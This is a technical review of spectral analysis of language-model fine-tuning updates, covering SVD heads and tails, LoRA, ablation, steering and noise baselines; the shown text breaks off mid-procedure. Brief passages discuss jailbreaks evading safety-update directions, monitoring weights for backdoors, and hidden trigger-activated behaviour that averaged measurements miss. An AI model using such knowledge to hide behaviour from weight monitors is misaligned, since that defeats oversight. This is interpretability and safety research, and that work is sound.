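# Do the leading directions of a fine-tuning update control the behaviour it produces? Spectral analysis, ablation and steering tests

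## What a fine-tuning update is, and what it means for a direction to carry behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large general dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant, to teach a model medicine or programming, or to make it refuse dangerous requests. A language model stores most of what it has learned in a few hundred large tables of numbers, called weight matrices, and fine-tuning changes these numbers. The update to a matrix, written ΔW, is the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before fine-tuning.

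Anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compute ΔW, even without the training data or any idea what the fine-tuning was for. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, breaks the update into separate directions and ranks them by strength. Often a few are far stronger than the rest. Those few may be the behaviour the model learned, but this has to be tested empirically, and the question has several parts that are easy to confuse.

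### An update as a list of directions

A weight matrix W takes in a vector of activations a, the numbers that the model has computed so far for one token (a word or fragment of a word), and puts out another vector, Wa. After fine-tuning, the output for the same input differs by ΔW·a. SVD writes the update as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The σ's, or singular values, are non-negative numbers in decreasing order. Component i, the i-th term of the sum, maps an activation a to σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ. The dot product vᵢ·a is how far the activation points along vᵢ, and multiplying it by σᵢ gives the amount of uᵢ in the output. The component's output therefore always lies on the line along uᵢ, and the activation affects only its size and sign.

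The square of σᵢ is the component's energy. The energies add up to the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, so each component has a definite share of the total. The k strongest components form the head of the update and the others form its tail. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, split updates this way and stress that the two names are "purely spectral at definition time". Eckart and Young showed in 1936 that the head is the closest matrix of rank k to ΔW in squared error. This result is only about the matrix's entries, so experiments are needed to find out what the head or tail does to the model.

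### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change all mn entries of a matrix W with m rows and n columns. The rank of ΔW, which is the number of components with σ above zero, can then be as large as the smaller of m and n. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains fewer numbers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze W and trained two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product is the update up to a fixed scaling factor: ΔW = BA. That leaves mr + rn numbers to train. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, this is 131,072 instead of about 16.8 million.

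A rank-16 LoRA update is the product BA of two learned matrices, so it has at most 16 nonzero singular values, whatever the model learned. In a weight matrix with 4,096 singular values, the other 4,080 are zero by construction. The update's low rank therefore comes from the training method and is not evidence about behaviour. Hu and colleagues chose this design because they hypothesised that the weight changes a task needs have a low "intrinsic rank". They found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where full rank is 12,288. Their result shows that a low-rank update can be enough, but it leaves open whether unconstrained training would find one.

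Full updates can be spread over far more directions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) decomposed the difference between two checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model and found that the ten strongest directions in each layer accounted for only 10 to 19 per cent of the variance. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examined the update that turned Qwen2.5-7B into the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the update is spread, averaged 478 in the attention matrices and 1,522 in the larger feed-forward (MLP) matrices. By contrast, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess-playing model trained with LoRA in which the matrix that changed most had 89 per cent of its energy in one direction. LoRA's cap on rank does not by itself explain this concentration, since a rank-16 update with evenly spread energy would have about 6 per cent in each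 direction.

### Where the hope came from

Interest in manipulating fine-tuning updates goes back to task arithmetic. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtracted a model's original weights θ from its fine-tuned weights, called the result a task vector τ, and built new models with weights θ + λτ for various scales λ. A negative λ moves the model away from the fine-tuned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the update from the original model, which cut the share of toxic generations from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent and barely raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia articles. A random vector of the same size in each layer left the share at 4.8 per cent, so the reduction depended on the direction of the change and not on its size alone. The experiment subtracted the whole update,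 so it doesn't show which part of the update reduced toxicity.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and object counted as unsafe, and ran parallel checks on Llama models. For the fifteen strongest directions of a safety update, they computed σᵢ(vᵢ·a), the amount each component adds to the layer's output for an input activation a. The values were large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round the safety training, produced values about as small as safe inputs did. The team also tested the effect of scaling ΔW down or up, but they scaled the whole update rather than single directions.

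Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) cite both works as the inspiration for *Watch the Weights*, which makes the strong claim that the principal directions of ΔW "encode key capabilities introduced during fine-tuning". They monitored models for backdoors and other anomalies using the top twenty singular vectors from each of two matrices in every layer.

### Removing a direction and steering with it

Two kinds of intervention test such a statement. Ablation takes a direction away, either from the weights or from the activations:

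- in the weights, W_tuned becomes W_tuned − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ;
- in the activations, h becomes h − (h·u)u, where h is the activation vector and u the direction at length one.

Steering pushes the activations along a direction while the model runs: h becomes h + cu, with a strength c that the experimenter picks. (Zhong and Raghunathan also use the word "steering" for the projection h − (h·u)u, which counts as ablation here.)

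Editing the weights removes only what fine-tuning added through that one component, while projection removes everything along u, including what the original model already wrote there. Projection also has to be repeated across layers, because later layers can write the direction back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projected its direction out at all 80 layers of the model it studied.

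Steering also differs from the update in that its strength does not depend on the input. A component of ΔW adds σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ, which varies with the input and may be zero for most text, whereas a steering vector with fixed c adds the same amount at every token. Steering along uᵢ can therefore show that a change in that direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but vᵢ·a must be measured on ordinary prompts to find out whether the fine-tuned model makes that change there. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out how closely the two kinds of change match inside an MLP block. For small changes, shifting the block's input and changing its weights have effects of the same form except for one term, the change in the block's last matrix multiplied by its hidden activations. Shifting the block's output can reproduce that term but shifting its input cannot,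 so what a steering result shows about the weights depends on where the steering is applied.

### Four claims

"These directions are the learned behaviour" can mean any of four things.

- Separation: the leading singular values stand clear of what a random matrix of the same shape and size would give.
- Necessity: the behaviour goes when the head is taken out of the fine-tuned model.
- Sufficiency: the behaviour appears when the head alone is added to the original model.
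- Specificity: the intervention changes this behaviour and leaves others alone.

Separation is a property of the spectrum, so establishing it doesn't require running the model. The other claims need interventions. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* gives formulas for two interventions on a chosen part S of the update. The first, W_base + tΔW_S, tests sufficiency by adding only that part to the base model as t goes from 0 to 1. The second, W_tuned − (1 − α)ΔW_S, tests necessity by removing that part from the fine-tuned model as α falls from 1 to 0.

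None of the claims follows from the others. If either of two components is enough to make a model refuse a request, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the model still refuses when one is removed. If a component in an early layer detects a trigger phrase and one in a later layer acts on the detection, both are necessary but neither is sufficient. A component can also appear necessary only because ablating it breaks the model. A test of specificity rules out this case, in which the model can no longer write sentences and so loses every behaviour, including the one of interest.

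A part of the update can also look important just because it is big. In the HuatuoGPT update, the MLP matrices hold 87.8 per cent of the energy. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* found that adding them alone recovered more of the medical gain than adding any other family of matrices it tested, but random subsets matched for size sometimes did as well or better. Zhang and colleagues raise the same worry about the head, which by definition has more energy per component than the tail, and write that a spectral split "does not by itself imply behavioral specialization".

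"Sufficient" and "specific" each have a second sense in this literature. "Sufficient" can mean enough to reproduce a behaviour once training is finished, or enough to learn it. Zhang and colleagues found that the head of a finished update, loaded by itself, reproduced most of the visible change in behaviour, but training confined to the head did not recover the full solution. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses "specificity" for whether another direction would have worked equally well. Its steering vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while random directions of equal length moved it by 0.001, so the size of the push does not explain the effect. Other behaviours may also have moved, and they would have to be measured to find out.

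### Why strength does not settle relevance

Let s be a score for the behaviour, for instance the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer. Let g be the gradient of s at the layer's output, that is, how fast the score rises as each output number rises. If the output changes by a small amount Δy, the score changes by about g·Δy. The update changes the output by ΔW·a, which is the sum of the terms σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ, and so

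Δs ≈ Σᵢ σᵢ (g·uᵢ)(vᵢ·a).

Each component's contribution is the product of its singular value, how strongly the input activates it (vᵢ·a), and how much the score responds to what it writes (g·uᵢ). SVD ranks components by singular value alone. A made-up example with two components shows how misleading this ranking can be.

| | Strong component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value σ | 10 | 1 |
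| Energy σ² | 100 | 1 |
| Input along v (v·a) | 0.02 | 1 |
| Score's response along u (g·u) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The weak component has a hundredth of the strong one's energy but 25 times its effect. A head of rank one would keep 99 per cent of this update's energy and about 4 per cent of its effect on the score. Which component has the larger effect can also change from one prompt to the next. If some trigger phrase raised v·a for the strong component from 0.02 to 1, its contribution would rise to 1.0, twice that of the weak one. A contribution can also be negative, meaning that the component weakens the behaviour. Jain and colleagues measured two of the three factors, σᵢ and vᵢ·a. They established that the strong directions respond to unsafe inputs, but did not measure how much a refusal depends on what each direction writes.

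Strong directions should still matter for the training loss. Plain gradient descent builds ΔW by adding up many small matrices, one per training token, each formed from that token's gradient and activation. A direction becomes strong when many of these matrices add to it. But the model learns many things at once from its training set, including format, length, tone and vocabulary. Whatever is most common in the data may dominate the spectrum, and the behaviour of interest may lie in weaker directions.

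Several measurements support this. *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a component's sensitivity as uᵢᵀGvᵢ, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the update. For a single token, with the loss as the score, this equals (g·uᵢ)(vᵢ·a), which is the formula without the singular value. The paper reports that trained LoRA adapters give substantial energy to components that are neutral or harmful for the task. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) trained adapters on maths questions paired with the worked reasoning of other questions. Keeping the leading directions lowered accuracy, keeping an intermediate range raised it, and keeping the trailing ones had little effect. This shows that strong directions can harm the task, although the training data was deliberately corrupted and ordinary adapters may not behave the same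 way.

The same study compared two ways of compressing an intact adapter. The method with the lower weight error (0.54 against 0.56) kept 3 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning, while the other kept 86 per cent. In this comparison, closeness to ΔW, which truncated SVD optimises, was a poor guide to behaviour.

Some researchers have still inferred a direction's relevance to the task from its strength. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions. The largest singular values of its weight matrices grew while the rest barely changed, and they called the corresponding directions the most task-relevant. They did not test this by removing those directions and measuring task performance. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) did intervene on directions in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, after finding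 that LoRA adds strong new ones unlike any in the original matrix. Scaling these down improved the model's predictions on pre-training text and barely reduced its performance on the fine-tuning task, so a large part of their effect was forgetting.

Both of these studies decomposed the full matrix W rather than ΔW, and they disagree about full fine-tuning. Si and colleagues report that the top singular vectors end up nearly orthogonal to the original ones, while Shuttleworth and colleagues report that they stay close. The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. Si and colleagues compared each vector with the one that held the same rank before fine-tuning, so two vectors that only swapped places would look entirely new. Shuttleworth and colleagues searched all the original vectors for the nearest match.

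Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the last matrix of a language model, which turns its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In ten models, changes along the weakest 5 per cent of the matrix's directions moved those scores less than random changes of equal length, yet altered the model's prediction several times as much. This happens because the choice between close candidates, such as "cup" and "glass", depends on a small difference between two scores. Although this matrix is not an update, ranking an update's directions by size can likewise understate how much the weak ones affect predictions.

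### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds for one prompt, one token position and one small change. The gradient g depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives through the model's remaining layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the Jacobian varies with the prompt and the position, and uses a version averaged over ordinary text. Such an average captures what a direction usually does but can miss what it does on the rare prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour.

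Layers also interact. Fine-tuning usually changes every layer, so the activation that reaches layer 20 already differs from the one the original model would have produced, and a sum over the components of one matrix leaves out that difference. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, notes that the computation downstream of a weight edit stays active and can compensate for it. A component may then seem unnecessary only because later layers compensated for its removal.

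Necessity and sufficiency are separate claims because g and a take different values in the original and tuned models. If the formula were exact, adding a component to the original model and removing it from the tuned one would shift the score by equal and opposite amounts, and the two claims would be the same. Work on task arithmetic gives partial evidence of how much this nonlinearity matters. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned linearised versions of vision-language models, whose output changes linearly with the weights, and found that adding and subtracting updates worked substantially better than in the ordinary models. Linearising would have made little difference if the ordinary models had already been close to linear.

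The last limit on the first-order formula is the size of the update. David and colleagues add the next term of the expansion, so that applying a fraction α of an update changes the score by about αb − α²c/2, where b is the initial slope and c the curvature. With b = 1 and c = 4, the first-order formula predicts a gain of 1 from the full update, while the second-order formula predicts a loss of 1 from the full update and a gain of 0.125 from a quarter of it. Their corrupted adapters behaved much like this. Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.6 per cent of school maths problems before fine-tuning and 23.7 per cent after it. When they severely compressed the adapter, which also shrank the update, the model solved 82.9 per cent. Shrinking alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the size of the update did not explain a small remainder.

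## Checking that the leading directions stand out from noise

Checking separation, the claim that an update's leading singular values exceed what chance would produce, takes four steps:

1. Confirm that the fine-tuned model started from the base model whose weights go into the subtraction.
2. Find out how much of the difference between them comes from rounding.
3. Compute the singular values of each ΔW and summarise how concentrated they are.
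4. Compute the same summary for a random matrix of the same shape.

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) applied all four steps to small models and to released models of up to 8 billion parameters. Altaf also included training runs that teach a model little or nothing, which show how closely a concentrated spectrum is related to behaviour.

### Finding the right base model

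The difference W_tuned − W_base is the fine-tuning update only if fine-tuning started from W_base, and the model published as the base is not always the starting point. Altaf found such a case in OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released weights from several stages of training. Cosine similarity is close to 1 for nearly identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.00 between the instruction-tuned model and the main version of the base model, but 0.995 between the instruction-tuned model and a late training checkpoint available only as a side branch. Altaf took that checkpoint to be the real parent, though without confirmation from the developers.

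Subtracting the wrong base model still gave a plausible spectrum. Stable rank is low when the strongest direction holds much of the energy. It was 4.4 times lower than that of noise for the difference between the unrelated models, and 4.2 times lower for the real update. Trained weight matrices are far from random, so the difference between two of them can look concentrated even if neither model descends from the other.

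A cosine catches this error with very little computation. In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, it was at least 0.99. Models that had much longer further training on code or mathematics had cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their true bases, so a value in that range does not rule out descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test of the null hypothesis that the two models were trained independently. The test compares a statistic such as the cosine with its values for many simulated copies of each model's weights. It still detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a descendant trained on a further 750 billion tokens. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) also used only weights, and correctly sorted ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints into three related and seven unrelated ones.

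Telling a parent from a sibling is harder. If models A and B come from the same parent, subtracting B from A gives A's update minus B's, and the leading directions of this difference may belong to either update. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this with a third model from the same family. Two independent updates from one parent usually point in almost unrelated directions. The differences from child A to the parent and from A to sibling B are more alike, because both contain A's update in reverse. This asymmetry helps identify which model came first.

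### How much of the update is rounding

Developers often store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format with eight significant bits. The bf16 numbers next to a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, so adding a change smaller than |w|/512 gives a result that rounds back to w. If training keeps its only copy of the weights in this format, rounding erases each of these small steps, so they never add up.

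*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) measured how much of the update is lost to rounding in models that control robots. A step of 0.00001 could not change any weight larger than about 0.004, and 88 per cent of the weights in the trained part of one model were above that size. Without a 32-bit copy of the weights, rounding erased at least 79 per cent of the changes to bf16 weights at every check. With the copy, no more than 0.2 per cent of that model's weights stayed unchanged in a step. The training loss showed little of this problem. In one comparison, it ended at 0.29 to 0.30 without a full copy and 0.26 with it, while success on the robot tasks differed by 10 to 14 percentage points.

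Altaf's first runs had the same fault. Between 77 and 98 per cent of the weights never changed, and the "update" was an artefact of rounding. When Altaf repeated the runs with 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

The simplest check is to count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for released models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of weights unchanged, against 36 to 92 per cent for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Most of reinforcement learning's apparent selectivity disappeared when the team raised the learning rate enough for small changes to survive rounding, so a zero in ΔW may mean only that rounding erased a small change.

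Rounding also adds error when developers train at full precision and convert the weights to bf16 at the end. For each released pair, Altaf simulated this error and took its largest singular value as a floor. Weyl's inequality limits how far adding one matrix can move the singular values of another, so rounding alone cannot create a direction above this floor. In most pairs, 91 to 100 per cent of directions were above it. In OLMo 2, only 13 per cent were above it for the preference-training stage, where 39 per cent of the entries were exactly zero, and only 3 per cent for the reinforcement-learning stage, where 52 per cent were zero. Most of the directions in those two updates may be rounding error.

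### Five measures of one spectrum

Researchers usually summarize a spectrum by the number of directions the update effectively uses. There are several ways to count these directions, and they can give opposite impressions. Let pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² be the share of energy in direction i, and qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ its share of the unsquared total.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1 per cent of the largest.
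- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of leading directions that together hold 90 per cent of the energy.
- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σqᵢ log qᵢ).
- The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ².
- The stable rank is 1/p₁, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

If all r singular values are equal, every measure gives r except the energy rank, which gives 0.9r. The measures differ more when one value is much larger than the rest. The table below applies them to an invented matrix with 1,000 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 999 equal to 1. It also gives Altaf's averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, after fine-tuning on 10,000 instructions with answers. These averages are fractions of the highest possible rank, and the noise is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

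| Measure | Invented matrix | Instruction update | Noise | Gap below noise (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 986 | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 891 | 0.541 | 0.716 | 25% |
| Participation ratio | 110 | 0.381 | 0.754 | 50% |
| Stable rank | 11 | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The invented matrix uses all of its 1,000 directions by the first measure and 11 by the last, and both numbers are correct. The first measure counts every direction that contributes anything. The last, stable rank, depends only on the strongest direction's share of the energy, and that direction has 100 times the energy of any other. The energy in the instruction update follows a similar pattern. Its strongest direction holds 4.2 per cent of the energy, compared with 0.6 per cent in noise, but many weak directions together still hold most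 of it.

Three of the measures belong, exactly or nearly, to the family R_α = (Σpᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). Setting α to 0 counts the nonzero directions, setting it to 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting it go to infinity gives the stable rank. A larger α gives the strong directions more weight in the sum. R_α never increases as α rises, even for noise, so a stable rank below the threshold count is not by itself evidence that an update's leading directions stand out. The gap between the update and noise on the same measure is more informative.

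Even that gap depends on the arbitrary cutoff used for the threshold count. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 10 per cent of the largest singular value widens the gap from 2 to 18 per cent. Altaf at first took "97 per cent of full rank" as a sign that fine-tuning looks almost like noise, and changed that view only after computing the stable rank. A report that an update is "nearly full rank" is of little use unless it also gives the value for a random matrix.

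### Where noise ends

The comparison in step 4 does not strictly require simulation. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the singular values of a large matrix are distributed when its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero. For an m by n matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, the largest singular value comes close to

s(√m + √n).

The noise edge is the approximate largest singular value of a large random matrix. For an m by n matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, it is s(√m + √n). The squared singular values of this matrix sum to about mns², and dividing that sum by the square of the edge gives a stable rank of mn/(√m + √n)². For a square matrix this is a quarter of the full rank, so a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024. Altaf took differences between random initialisations, and their stable ranks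 matched the formula to within 0.01 of full rank for every matrix shape in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Placing the edge for a real update requires a value for s. The simplest choice gives the random matrix the same total energy as the update, but that total includes the strong directions, so they raise the edge they have to exceed. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) instead estimates the noise from the median singular value, which a few strong directions hardly affect. The largest singular value of a finite random matrix also fluctuates around the edge and sometimes exceeds it. To avoid counting such values as signal, *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) uses a slightly higher cutoff based on the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes these fluctuations.

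### When a direction becomes visible

A singular value above the edge is evidence of structure, but its singular vectors may still be mostly noise. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) calculated how noisy they are by adding a known component θuvᵀ to a random matrix and comparing the leading singular vectors of the sum with u and v.

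Suppose the noise in a large square matrix is scaled so that the edge is at 2. If the planted strength θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at 2, and its vectors are unrelated to u and v. If θ is above 1, the largest singular value approaches θ + 1/θ, and the squared overlap between the recovered vector and the true one approaches 1 − 1/θ². An overlap of 1 means perfect recovery.

| Planted strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true vector |
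|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 1.73 | 2.31 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

For a rectangular matrix, let c be the short side divided by the long side, and let the noise entries have variance 1 divided by the long side. The edge is at 1 + √c, and a planted direction becomes visible once its strength θ exceeds the fourth root of c. Nishikawa and colleagues checked the overlap formula on simulated 500 by 1,000 matrices. For a planted strength of 2, the average squared overlap was 0.860, compared with a predicted 0.861.

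These numbers affect every later experiment that uses the vectors. With θ = 1.2 the singular value is above the edge, so the component passes a test for separation. But projecting the recovered vector out of the activations would leave 69 per cent of the true direction's squared length. If the behaviour then survived, it might be because the experiment removed mostly the wrong direction.

Gavish and Donoho therefore set a stricter cutoff. Leaving out a component of strength θ adds θ² to the squared error. Keeping it, with its observed singular value y = θ + 1/θ and its inaccurate singular vectors, adds θ² + y² − 2θy(1 − 1/θ²). The two errors are equal when θ = √3 (about 1.73), where y = 4/√3 (about 2.31). Below that, including the component makes the estimate worse. When the noise level is unknown, the equivalent cutoff for a square matrix is 2.858 times the median singular value.

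The word "noise" can mislead here because in the statistical problem it means measurement error, which hides the matrix of interest. In an update, every entry is part of the fine-tuned model, and a component below the edge acts on activations just as one above it does. Altaf's tests with random updates (discussed again under matched controls) show that random weight changes can do a lot of damage. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), a study of the training method Muon, treats the edge as a reference scale and also cautions that it does not separate signal from noise exactly or determine which components are best for the model's loss.

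### Does the random-matrix model fit real updates?

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) treats a fine-tuning update as a few strong, task-related directions plus independent noise left over from many small training steps, and applies Gavish and Donoho's cutoff to each matrix. The paper checks this directly on one matrix from Llama-3.2-3B. Thirty of its 3,072 singular values are above the cutoff, and the rest lie at or below the noise edge. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the Marchenko–Pastur law, the full update scores 93.1 and the part below the cutoff scores 94.0.

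The score does not fully support their conclusion that no signal remains in the discarded part. A random matrix of this size should score about 99, because its singular values follow the law very closely. The discarded part scored 94, so it resembles noise but differs from it measurably. Altaf's average spectra look different, decaying slowly into a long tail with no sharp drop after the leading directions.

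The assumption most likely to fail is that the noise entries are independent. Training changes weights through shared activations and gradients, so neighbouring entries of ΔW can move together, and correlated noise has a different edge. *ScreeNOT* (2020) derives an optimal cutoff for that case. The planted-direction formulas also assume that the signal is independent of the noise, but *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) points out that the directions a network learns depend on its random initial weights. The paper's extended theory correctly describes image classifiers trained on a simple task, where a few strong directions emerge from an otherwise unchanged bulk. It does not describe the pretraining of GPT-style language models, which reshapes the whole spectrum. The paper studied full weight matrices, not fine-tuning updates, but its result is a reason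 to test whether an update's spectrum consists of a few spikes above noise before relying on that model.

### Released models

None of these doubts affects the basic finding that updates are much more concentrated than random matrices. Altaf measured thirteen released pairs: seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, three successive stages of OLMo 2, and three specialists in code or mathematics. The updates were at 91 to 99 per cent of full rank by the threshold count, but their stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Each update had on average between 22 and 243 singular values per matrix above the largest expected in a random matrix of the same size. Leaving out the strongest direction changed the results little, so a single outlier does not explain the concentration.

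Concentration varied widely. The released instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B had a stable rank of 0.280, the highest of the thirteen, while Altaf's own instruction tuning of the same base model gave 0.097. A single number for "instruction tuning" would therefore be misleading. The comparison cannot explain the difference, because nobody outside the company that released the first model knows exactly how it was trained.

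A random matrix is also a weak baseline. Even before any fine-tuning, the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B have a stable rank of 0.178, well below the 0.436 for a random matrix. Altaf's updates were on average more concentrated than these weights too, but not in every type of matrix.

### The same spectrum without the behaviour

If concentration came from learning to follow instructions, training on other text should produce less of it. Altaf tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on about the same number of tokens of four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. The shuffled articles keep their vocabulary and word frequencies, but there is hardly anything else to learn from them.

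Two more runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Both started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model and used the same 10,000 pairs. In the control run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, so there was no consistent preference to learn.

| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen | Energy in top direction, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 | Energy in top direction, SmolLM2 |
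|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 4.0% | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| Python code | 0.094 | 3.8% | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 9.0% | 0.009 | 21.0% |
| DPO | 0.053 | 5.8% | – | – |
| DPO, half the pairs swapped | 0.055 | 5.7% | – | – |
| None (noise) | 0.436 | 0.6% | 0.354 | 0.5% |

Instruction tuning does not produce an unusual stable rank. On Qwen, its stable rank is within 0.005 of the values for Wikipedia and code, and on SmolLM2 it lies between them. The training data does have some effect, since the differences on SmolLM2 are much larger than those between repeated runs. Code runs took fewer training steps than instruction runs, but this does not explain the difference in their stable ranks, because matching the steps increased it on both models.

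The scrambled text gave the most concentrated update on both models. Altaf suspected that its top directions push the model towards frequent words. They did align with word frequency in the last third of Qwen's layers, but so did the top directions from instructions and code, so this does not explain why the scrambled text's update was more concentrated. The cause remains unknown, but the result still complicates the interpretation of spectra, because the strongest leading direction in the experiment came from text from which a model learns almost nothing useful.

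The DPO control is more direct because it removes one behaviour and keeps nearly everything else the same. On about 190 pairs that neither model had seen, the model trained on real preferences favoured the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time, and the control did so 51 per cent of the time, which is chance. A second run on real preferences reached 74 per cent, so these percentages are rough. The two updates had the same total size, and their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055, a difference of about 1/200 of their distance from noise. At this strength of training, almost none of the concentration comes from learning the preferences.

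### Why the sign of an update matters

Two updates with equal spectra can still point in different directions, so Altaf also compared the directions. For each matrix, let U_A and U_B hold the 16 strongest output directions of updates A and B. Their subspace overlap is the sum of the squared entries of U_AᵀU_B, divided by 16. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.04 for random directions in Qwen's matrices. The overlap was 0.28 between two DPO runs on real preferences, which had different random seeds and largely different data, and 0.27 between the real run and the swapped control. By this measure, the control resembles real preference training about as closely as a second real run does.

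Subspace overlap ignores sign. Negating ΔW replaces every uᵢ in its SVD with −uᵢ, which leaves the singular values and the space spanned by the vectors unchanged. All five rank measures and the subspace overlap are therefore the same for an update and its negative. Yet the two can have opposite effects on behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by subtracting an update that had made it more toxic.

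At the start of DPO training, each preference pair moves the weights in proportion to the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's. Swapping the two answers moves the weights in the opposite direction along the same line. A control run with half its pairs swapped can therefore use many of the same directions as a real run, while its updates for and against the preference cancel.

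The ordinary cosine between two updates keeps the sign. It multiplies the matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the two sizes. Altaf's results were:

| Updates compared | Subspace overlap | Signed cosine |
|---|---|---|
| First and second real DPO runs | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| First real run and swapped control | 0.27 | 0.040 |
| Second real run and swapped control | – | 0.001 |

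A cosine of 0.084 is small, but independent random matrices of this size, up to several million entries, would give almost exactly zero. Runs on different kinds of text show the same contrast between the two measures. For example, instructions and code had a subspace overlap of 0.20 on Qwen but a cosine of 0.003. Fine-tuning seems to use some directions whatever the data, so finding them again in a second update is weak evidence that both updates do the same thing.

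The cosine does not isolate the preference signal either. The first real run and the control used the same 10,000 pairs, which could make their updates similar for reasons unrelated to preference. The second real run shared 16 per cent of its pairs with each of them, so it is fairer to compare its cosine with the first real run (0.084) to its cosine with the control (0.001). But about half of the pairs it shared with the control had reversed labels in the control's data, so some of that gap may come from individual shared examples rather than a general preference.

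Altaf ran the swapped control only once, on a model with half a billion parameters and with fairly weak preference learning. The main runs used only two seeds each, and the scrambled-text runs used one. Larger models or stronger preference training might have a clearer effect on the spectrum. The signed cosine also compares whole updates, so it does not show whether the difference between real and swapped preferences is in the leading directions or in the tail.

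## Removing or keeping part of the update in the weights

An update and its negative have the same singular values, so testing behaviour requires running the model. The most direct test is to split each ΔW into its leading singular directions (the head) and the rest (the tail), add each part separately to the base model, and measure how the resulting models behave.

### Building the four models

The procedure has four steps:

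1. Compute the SVD of every ΔW and choose how many components, k, go into the head.
2. Subtract the head from ΔW to get the tail.
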